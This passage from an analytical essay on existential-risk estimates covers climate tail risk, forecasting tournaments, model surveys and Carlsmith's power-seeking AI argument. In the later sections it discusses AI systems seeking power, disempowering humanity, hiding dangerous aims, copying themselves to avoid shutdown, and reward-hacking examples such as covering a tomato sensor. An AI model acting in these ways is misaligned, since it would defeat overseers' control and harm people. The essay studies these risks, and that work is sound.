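Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but concluded in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He went through those conditions in his 2010 draft.

One condition is that the loss has no upper limit. Nordhaus imagines a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10 followed by a million zeros. No society behaves like this, and Nordhaus thinks it is more realistic to treat the end of consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

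The theorem also holds only if the tail is heavy enough. Nordhaus looked at ten-year falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Most of the worst falls came from wars and swings in commodity prices. His estimates of k ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on how he chose the disasters. At k = 3, the theorem would hold only if α were at least 4, which he considers higher than people's normal dislike of risk. But his lowest values of k come from the most severe collapses, so the tail may be heavier where it matters most. His data also cover single countries, which can trade with their neighbours and get aid from them after a collapse, as a ruined planet could not.

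Nordhaus also argued that climate sensitivity has an upper limit. Over the last 400,000 years temperature and carbon dioxide rose and fell together, partly because warmth releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation exaggerates how much warming the gas causes. Nordhaus therefore used it to set an upper bound of around 12 °C per doubling of carbon dioxide. This bound removes the infinity if sensitivity is the only source of the heavy tail. It is less reassuring about the physical risk, because those 400,000 years were mostly ice ages and the worry is about a climate much hotter than today's.

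They also disagreed about the figures. Weitzman had combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity from the IPCC's 2007 report and assumed a 5% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause over 10 °C of warming, once methane and other slow feedbacks were included. Nordhaus objected to averaging the extreme ends of separate studies and said Weitzman had no evidence for how large an allowance he made for feedbacks. Weitzman replied that he had relied on three published studies, and that even a 2% chance would be disturbing. Without the slow feedbacks, the median study in his sample gave a 5% chance of more than 6.4 °C. The IPCC's 2021 range implies about a 5% chance of more than 5 °C, so very high sensitivity now appears less likely.

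Weitzman didn't think his argument depended on a literal infinity. An economist can remove the infinity by capping the loss or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where the cap or cut goes, and there's little evidence to guide that choice. He also noted that Nordhaus used the same kind of loss formula in his climate model, with an α of 2. He doubted that people could safely wait for clear signs of danger before changing course, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide they add is still in the air after a century and about 20% after a thousand years.

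Weitzman has the stronger argument about cost-benefit analysis, since a policy that looks optimal only because its designer left out the worst cases isn't much use. But the theorem doesn't show how likely extinction is, because one of its assumptions is that consumption could fall to nearly nothing. Weitzman wrote that the most catastrophic extremes were unlikely ever to happen.

### The Climate Endgame dispute

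If the worst cases can dominate a decision, it would help to know more about them. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the possibility of worldwide collapse or extinction from climate change "a dangerously underexplored topic". They pointed out that climate change had contributed to the collapse or transformation of many earlier societies and played a role in each of the five great mass extinctions. In the worst IPCC scenarios, the planet would be as hot by the 22nd century as it last was in the Early Eocene, about 50 million years ago.

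Kemp and colleagues also worried about how disasters might combine. They calculated that by 2070 about two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, compared with about 30 million today. Some of these places would be in two countries with nuclear weapons. Kemp said in the University of Cambridge's press release, *Climate change* (2022), that facing faster warming without studying the worst cases was "naive risk-management at best".

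In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie replied that scientists already paid plenty of attention to extremes. Two extreme scenarios, RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of scenario mentions in the impact sections of recent IPCC reports. Burgess and colleagues also objected that Kemp and colleagues had used SSP3-7.0 in their calculations, which assumed a world with no climate policy that still relied heavily on coal in 2100. They considered SSP2-4.5 a more plausible high-end scenario, and cited a projected loss of about 2% to 15% of world output by 2100 at that level of warming. Even in a pessimistic economic future, output per person would more than double in most countries.

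In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues answered that counting mentions of scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. That seems right, because someone who uses RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields in Kansas has used an extreme scenario but hasn't studied whether societies would collapse. Researchers could easily have overused an implausible emissions path and still neglected the worst outcomes.

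On emissions, the 2026 scenarios support Burgess and colleagues more than Kemp and colleagues, since the High scenario ends the century well below SSP3-7.0. But it is also well above SSP2-4.5, so Burgess and colleagues set their ceiling too low. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke writes that one of the claims he disputed was that the world was on track for as much as 3.9 °C by 2100. Few people would now call that the likely outcome, but it could happen if climate policies were rolled back and climate sensitivity then turned out to be high.

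Burgess and colleagues' economic figures also can't show whether collapse is possible. Projections based on the past relationship between temperature and economic output describe economies that keep working, and they leave out the wars and failed states that worry Kemp and colleagues.

Burgess and colleagues also argued for caution on the grounds that exaggerated warnings do harm. They cited forced sterilisation and abortion after the population scares of the 1960s and 1970s, and an international survey in which 45% of young people reported that thoughts about climate change hurt their daily lives. The survey doesn't show how much of that distress came from exaggerated forecasts rather than accurate ones. These harms are good reasons to check a frightening claim carefully before publishing it, but they aren't evidence that it's false.

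### The chance that warming kills everyone

Ord gave climate change a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. His estimate mostly reflects the possibility that he and the scientists he relied on had missed something. It wasn't based on a specific way for heat to kill everyone, and in *The Precipice* he wrote that many coastal areas would stay cool enough to live in even after 20 °C of warming.

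For his book-length report *Climate change and longtermism*, John Halstead built several models of direct extinction from climate change and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all of future time. He thinks clean technology and climate policy have made the worst emissions unlikely, and he doubts that even extreme warming would kill everyone. Some of the damage would also be very slow. On current policy, he expects the sea to rise by about 75 centimetres this century and by 10 metres over 10,000 years. Thorstad also thinks Ord's figure is far too high. He mainly disputes the step from extreme warming to extinction, for which he finds little argument in Ord's book.

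Halstead's estimate is for extinction caused directly by the climate, while Ord's also covers an unrecoverable collapse. The forum version of *Climate change problem profile*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, separates direct extinction from the indirect effect of climate change on other dangers, such as war. It gives a guess of about 1 in 1,000 for the indirect effect, at most ten times its figure for direct extinction. One commenter objected to the post's focus on direct extinction, saying that essentially no serious researcher argues that it has a significant chance of happening.

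A rough calculation shows how much the risk estimates depend on the step from extreme warming to catastrophe. Suppose the world has a 10% chance of following something like the High scenario and, independently, a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 5 °C, so the chance of both is 0.5%. If that were the only dangerous combination, it would have to end in an existential catastrophe one time in five to produce Ord's 1 in 1,000, and kill everyone one time in 500 to produce Halstead's 1 in 100,000. The 10% is invented for the example. Climate scientists could improve both the 10% and the 5% without settling whether one in five or one in 500 is closer to the truth.

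The Early Eocene is some evidence for the lower figure. The planet was over 10 °C hotter than in pre-industrial times, and mammals, including early primates, did well. Kemp and colleagues can reply that the present warming is much faster, and that farming and large cities have never existed in such a climate. That is a strong reason to fear famine and collapse but a weaker reason to expect extinction, which would require the harm to reach every group of people in every habitable place, including places that had become warmer and more comfortable.

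Some researchers think low estimates answer the wrong question. *Existential Change*, a chapter in a book on global risk, accuses other writers of asking whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable because this is easier to answer than whether it could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways. Kemp (2023) argues that "Is climate change an existential threat?" isn't a sensible question, and that existing definitions of "existential" aren't useful for assessing catastrophic risk. The complaint about low estimates is fair when someone uses Halstead's figure to dismiss the risk of a climate-driven war, because a model that leaves out war can't show that warming won't cause one. But the omission doesn't show that the risk is high, and a war that warming helped to start would have to kill everyone to count as extinction.

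## Surveys, tournaments and the wording of the question

Nobody has measured how often an extreme hazard goes on to kill everyone, so many researchers ask people to estimate the risk. The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Thorstad took his figures for biological risk from it. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts on subjects such as foreign elections and the price of gold. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general.

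The economist Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, describes the design's four stages in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their numbers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants also wrote over five million words explaining their forecasts.

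Every participant had to estimate the chances of extinction and of catastrophe by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction meant a population below 5,000, so the definition was slightly broader than the death of every human being.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

Forecasting tournaments normally pay the people who turn out to be right. That can't work for extinction by 2100, because the deadline is most of a century away and anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to collect the prize.

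Human survival to 2100 wouldn't do much to show whether the AI experts or the superforecasters were right either. The experts ended the tournament with a median estimate of 3% for extinction by AI, and the superforecasters with 0.38%. The implied chances of avoiding it are 97% and 99.62%, so survival is less than 3% more probable on the superforecasters' view than on the experts'.

The organisers paid for things they could score sooner. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash. Participants could also earn bonuses for predicting each other's forecasts, which the institute calls intersubjective accuracy. If the others are trying to be accurate, predicting their forecasts should draw on much the same evidence as predicting the events themselves. But a crowd can share a mistake, and then a participant earns more by predicting the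 mistake than by noticing it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that the participants who best predicted other participants' estimates gave lower estimates of every risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. Critics of extinction forecasts can fairly cite both results. But the typical estimate was low, so participants who simply assumed that everyone else agreed with them would have scored better if their own estimates were low.

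### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Extinction by natural causes | 0.004% | About the same |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
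| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |

One of Karger's favourite results is that the groups agreed about the risk from natural causes such as asteroids. He had wondered whether experts exaggerate every small probability, but they didn't exaggerate this one. The shared figure works out at about 1 in 2 million a year, well below even the strictest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated from how long humanity has survived. The groups had a long record to consult for natural causes but not for AI and nuclear war, where their estimates differed by a factor of seven or eight.

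Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the organisers gave participants background reading that included earlier experts' estimates, and a forecast copied from an earlier estimate can't confirm it. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just one random philosopher's opinion.

Where participants disagreed with Ord, they differed on the order of the risks as well as their size. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as an engineered germ to cause extinction, while Ord thinks engineered pandemics are over 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. His broader definition could explain some of that gap, but the gap is still a problem for anyone who treats his numbers as a reliable ranking. Both groups of participants agreed with him in ranking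 AI first. That position also makes the AI estimate the most exposed to the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the top item in a ranking of noisy guesses to be too high.

Individual forecasts also vary widely around the medians. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate for extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that seven of 163 participants put the chance of extinction by AI at exactly zero, and five of 157 did so for extinction from any cause. Most of them were presumably rounding, since someone who really means zero has ruled out changing their mind.

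The results may also depend on who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas. Selection may also have worked the other way. Karger thinks the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the exercise would be no fun, so those who did join may be more worried than is typical. Nobody knows which of these effects is largest, and I wouldn't try to correct the medians for them.

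### Why few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that argument would bring the two groups together. The experts' median forecast for extinction by AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This cut the gap from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger doesn't attribute all of the experts' shift to persuasion, because news at the time suggested that people were paying more attention to AI safety.

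Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the format. One said they had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. They then usually waited over a week for a response, and by then they no longer remembered the details well. Another said they had never had a conversation in an online comment thread that changed anyone's mind, and they kept wanting to set up a call.

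Perfectly rational people who share their evidence for four months should end up closer together. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants may not have done so because they looked for support for what they already believed, a tendency that may be stronger when forecasts won't be tested in the forecasters' lifetime. In support, the researchers report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

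That pattern also has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI to improve exponentially and become dangerous in 2060 should make unremarkable forecasts for 2024. Karger makes nearly the same point in the interview, saying that near the start of a curve it's very hard to tell whether it will stay flat or shoot upwards.

### A percentage or "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked for percentages, their median answers were a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. These are close to the experts' medians, but the similarity alone doesn't show that the public and the experts agree.

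In a follow-up survey, the institute asked people from the same sample the question in a different way. It first showed them ten events with their probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to answer by filling in the X in "1 in X".

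| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for "1 in X" after examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A difference this large means that most respondents had no stable number in mind. They had a feeling, perhaps that extinction is possible but unlikely, and gave whatever number looked small on the form.

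The percentage form pushes estimates up, and the "1 in X" form pushes them down. People usually see percentages used for things like elections and rain, and the smallest whole percentage above zero is already 1 in 100. To give the follow-up's median answer as a percentage, a respondent would have had to write 0.0000067%, which few people would think of doing. With the "1 in X" form, people usually meet long odds in connection with lotteries, and the examples showed respondents how large X could be. Their median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to the example of 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president.

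The follow-up changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. A commenter proposed a much better experiment, in which some people would see rare events as percentages and others would see fairly common events as odds, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

The second form of the question produced an answer of 1 in 15 million for all causes combined, about 600 times lower than the tournament's median for natural causes alone. There's no particular reason to think this form brought people closer to the truth, though critics may be tempted to treat its answer as people's real belief and the 5% as an illusion.

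The tournament's experts and superforecasters weren't asked the "1 in X" question, so we can only guess how far the problem extends to them. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect, because most experts already had views about these risks and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed but was still concerned, because an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would still be a factor of several hundred, enough to reduce 3% to less than 1 in 10,000.

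Ord's example slightly supports the employee's side. He states his estimates as odds and still puts the risk from AI at 1 in 10, so the format doesn't force a low answer from someone who has thought about the subject for years. It would be more useful to know how the format affects AI researchers who have thought about extinction only briefly, since many survey respondents may be closer to them than to Ord.

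### The first forecasts to come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the educated public, whose typical member would have ranked around the third percentile of the tournament.

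Individual participants did not beat two trivial rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to AI's actual results on three standard tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

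| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four outcomes were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, the ratio of the probabilities that the experts and the other forecasters gave the whole set. They clearly aren't independent, since a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four misses, just as a single bad idea could have caused many of the failed climate forecasts. Each outcome on its own favours the experts by a factor of only two to four.

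Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. In these examples, expecting faster change made the experts more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

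The tournament's data give little support for concluding that the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction must be too low because they have been wrong about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of long-run risk and found correlations close to zero. The comparison might have missed a modest connection, since there were so few questions and many were easy, but so far the track records give little reason to favor either side.

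The superforecasters' low estimate also depended only partly on expecting slow progress. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked them to suppose that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in every area, would exist by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%, still well below the experts' estimate. Most of the remaining disagreement must be about what very capable AI would do and how people would respond to it, and scores on mathematics problems can't settle that.

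Superforecasters and experts were equally accurate on these questions, which weakens one argument for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimate. Before 2025, a critic could say that superforecasters had earned more trust because they had a proven record and the experts didn't.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and a single topic. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. It found the worried experts through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Since the institute chose people because they disagreed, the gap between them doesn't show how far apart experts and forecasters are in general.

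The question this time was about existential catastrophe by 2100. The term included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

Participants read, argued online and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the new attention to AI from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, so even this small change wasn't all due to the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement.

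The institute also asked them to look for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said that if it happened their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Worried participants would become less worried if there was no such finding by 2030. On average, though, participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or just over one percentage point.

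The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the worried group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger takes this to mean that much of the disagreement is about timing. That reading fits the groups' median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, which were 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics.

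I'd be careful with the 30%, however, because "severe harm" covered extinction, a halving of the population, and a world in which people rated their wellbeing below 4 out of 10. The institute had lengthened the period and widened the range of bad outcomes, so nobody can tell how much of the agreement came from each change. A sceptic could expect a miserable society in the year 2700 without expecting AI to kill everyone.

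Some of the disagreement was not specific to AI. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. The two groups were using different reference classes, and after eight weeks of discussion neither had been persuaded to adopt the other's.

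### AI researchers and language models

One of the largest surveys of AI researchers, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 respondents gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%, according to a comparison in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). The average is much higher because some answers were very high. The middle 90% ranged from zero to 70%.

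The survey question covers both extinction and a world in which people survive without control of their future, though news reports often present the answers as what experts think about extinction alone. It also sets no deadline, so the result isn't comparable with the tournament's 3% for extinction by 2100. Building AI systems doesn't give researchers any special practice at judging how humanity might end. The survey does show that serious concern isn't confined to a few activists, and that the field is far from a consensus.

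On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the same question, word for word. Each model had to give a probability between 0 and 1, a range, a main cause and a short explanation, and he repeated every query five times. The median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models'. About 88% of the models' answers gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

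The narrow range of answers may reflect shared training rather than knowledge. Language models learn from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably include the published surveys, and developers then train them further in how to answer. About 18% of the explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk himself concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments, so their agreement is less impressive than it would be among 241 people who had studied the question separately. Asking more models of this kind mostly measures the same body of text again.

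Individual models aren't very consistent either. Kauk's figures imply that nearly half of the variation among single answers came from repeating the same question to the same model at the same setting. He used only one wording, in English, and given the experiment with "1 in X", another wording might not produce 10%.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from about 7% among the cheapest models to 13% among the most expensive. This result is harder to explain as models repeating published opinion. More capable models might assess the danger more accurately, or they might have been trained on more of the writing by people who worry about AI. Price is also a crude measure of ability. Newer models gave estimates that were closer together but no higher.

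Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their answers change. Until someone does that, a reader who cites the models' 10% as support for Ord's 1 in 10 may be counting Ord's estimate twice.

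## Estimates built by multiplying steps and ranking threats

Survey respondents seldom explain how they reached their estimates. Some researchers instead break a catastrophe into steps, estimate the chance of each and multiply, so that critics can see which number they dispute. Carlsmith (2021) did this for AI in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while working at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of research on such dangers. He estimated the chance that people will lose control of the future by 2070 to AI systems that seek power nobody meant them to have, so his figure covers existential catastrophe, not just extinction.

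His argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people. They appear in the table as "advanced agents". Each percentage assumes that the steps above it have happened, and the last two columns show the total after a change of ten percentage points.

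| Step, by 2070 | Chance | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced agents are possible and affordable | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% |
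| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% (at 100%) |
| All six changed together | – | 1.6% | 12.7% |

Carlsmith's total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

or about 5%. Changing one step by ten points never moves the total by more than 1.3 points, but changing them all in the same direction moves it across an eightfold range. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, he got anything from about 1% to about 40%. He also admitted that his central estimate wandered between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

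In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to over 10%. The note didn't revise the six numbers, so a reader can't tell which of them had changed. Raising each of the first five by only a seventh, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 74%, would bring the estimate to just over 10%. Treating the first two steps as certain and leaving the others unchanged would give 9.9%.

The two steps at 40% lower the total the most. Carlsmith expects it to be very hard to build an advanced agent that would never seek power, because developers select systems by their behaviour and don't directly control their objectives. But he thinks penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot. On disempowerment, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage is equivalent to about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity permanently losing control.

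### Why the estimate might be too high

The case for expecting AI systems to seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all have a reason to want money, computers and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this case conflates separate claims. Power would help most agents achieve their goals, but it doesn't follow that they would pursue it, since agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Carlsmith's conclusion also requires agents that would take power from everyone permanently, and an agent that pursues power might stop far short of that.

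Defenders usually reply that developers will get the goals wrong, as they already have in many small cases. A system rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but says they are much too small to support the argument. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would technically be misaligned, but it would not cause humans to lose control of the future. For the argument to work, a system would have to give so little weight to human control that some other goal could outweigh it. He thinks that broad training makes this less likely, and that the best examples of misplaced goals come from very simple systems.

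Some of Thorstad's evidence is thin. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can recognise a monstrous plan when someone describes it, but it doesn't show what a more capable agent would do in the middle of a long task. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with dangerous aims would have a reason to hide them.

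His distinction between finding power useful and seizing it is still a good one, and people who argue from instrumental convergence alone have no answer to it. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith, who never claimed that the steps were certain. Carlsmith's 40% for difficult alignment and 65% for trillion-dollar damage multiply to 26%. To lower his total, a critic has to argue that 26% is too high, and it isn't enough to show that the steps are unproven.

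Aschenbrenner's *Alignment report reviewer questions* (2021), one of the reviews Open Philanthropy requested, disputes the report's step from serious damage to disempowerment. He argues that China and Amazon are powerful agents whose aims differ from everyone else's, but rivals and laws keep them in check. A rogue AI would likewise face many other AI systems that people could use against it. Carlsmith replies that chimpanzees lost control of their future even though humans compete with each other and no single human conquered them. Competition among AI systems, he argues, protects people only if some of the strongest competitors are on their side.

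They also disagree about whether the systems would all go wrong together. Aschenbrenner finds it implausible that American and Chinese military AIs, built to fight each other, would fail in the same way. Carlsmith thinks they could fail for an obvious shared reason, that nobody may have worked out how to build a safe one. Carlsmith's argument seems better on whether the systems would have faulty objectives, but Aschenbrenner's doesn't require every system to be safe. Two unsafe systems that obstructed each other might give people more time, though Carlsmith expects any such protection to be temporary. If Aschenbrenner's objection halved the chance of disempowerment to 20%, the total would fall to 2.6%.

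### Why multiplying steps can give too low an answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. As titotal recounts, Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 1.6%.

One surprise doesn't prove that the method was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. Silver said the following May that early scepticism had been fair, according to The Washington Times (2016), though by then he gave his initial figure as 5%. How the odds moved during the campaign is better evidence against the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *the multiple stage fallacy*, points out that when Trump had passed four of the six stages, Silver's method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Bettors on prediction markets put it at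 74%.

Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI, blames a mistake about correlation. A candidate who survives four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so the later stages are no longer even bets. Suppose that a fifth of candidates are strong and pass each stage 90% of the time, while the rest are weak and pass 40% of the time. An unknown candidate then has a 50% chance at the opening stage, just as Silver assumed. But the chance of passing all six is

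(0.2 × 0.9^6) + (0.8 × 0.4^6) = 0.11

or 11%, seven times the answer from multiplying six halves. Among candidates who have passed four stages, 87% are strong, and the chance of passing the last two is 72%. These inputs are invented, so the near match with the markets is a coincidence.

Staying in a race can also change its conditions. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* (2016) says Trump became a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016, by which time he had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to favour him.

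Yudkowsky describes two other faults. People who list the stages on one route to an event often forget that other routes lead to it. They also avoid giving any stage an extreme probability, so anyone can make the event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, and a sceptic will be tempted to keep adding them. Ten stages at 80% each give a combined probability of 11%, and twenty give 1%.

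Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the odds that cryonics would work. Kaufman replied that his percentages were conditional on the earlier stages. He wanted to see more cases where people had used the method, and how they turned out, before anyone called it a fallacy. titotal also defends listing the stages, because a campaign can fail in many ways. A forecaster who ignored them would have overrated earlier candidates such as Herman Cain, who led briefly and then collapsed.

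Carlsmith was aware of these problems, and each of his percentages assumes that the earlier steps have happened. He also recast the argument in three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%, but he doubted that this removed much bias because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He acknowledged that his product is a lower bound because it leaves out some routes, such as people building dangerous agents out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for these. He also warned that forecasters who skip the steps and guess the conclusion directly can overlook how many things have to happen first.

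He may not have adjusted far enough, because it's hard to imagine a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and judge from there how much worse things would get. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares reached 77% with the three-step version, and thought even that was probably too low because he hadn't fully allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah put his own numbers into the six steps and got 3%, later revised to about 4%. He was slightly more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies. The method helps show where people disagree, but it does little to settle the disagreement when it can produce both 4% and 77%.

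A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post about Carlsmith's report, objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% confident that power-seeking AI won't cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because people are rightly over 95% confident that many bad things won't happen. Whether that confidence is justified here depends on the evidence for each step.

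Multiplication also widens the range of error in both directions. If each of six numbers is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. titotal notes that multiplying many uncertain numbers tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which looks like a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten. Such an estimate can easily be ten times too high or too low. This error matters more when someone compares several such estimates and picks the highest.

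### The optimizer's curse

Suppose two threats each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and a researcher's estimate of each is independently as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The higher estimate will be 1 in 100 unless both are too low, so it will be too high three times out of four. With ten such threats, the highest estimate will be too high 99.9% of the time. This effect, called the optimizer's curse, comes from focusing on the highest of several noisy estimates, and it can occur even if the researcher isn't pessimistic.

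The curse can also put the wrong threat first. In an example from titotal, threat A has a true risk of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. The researcher gets B almost right, at 1.1%, but overestimates A by a factor of eight, at 2%, and so ranks A as the greater danger.

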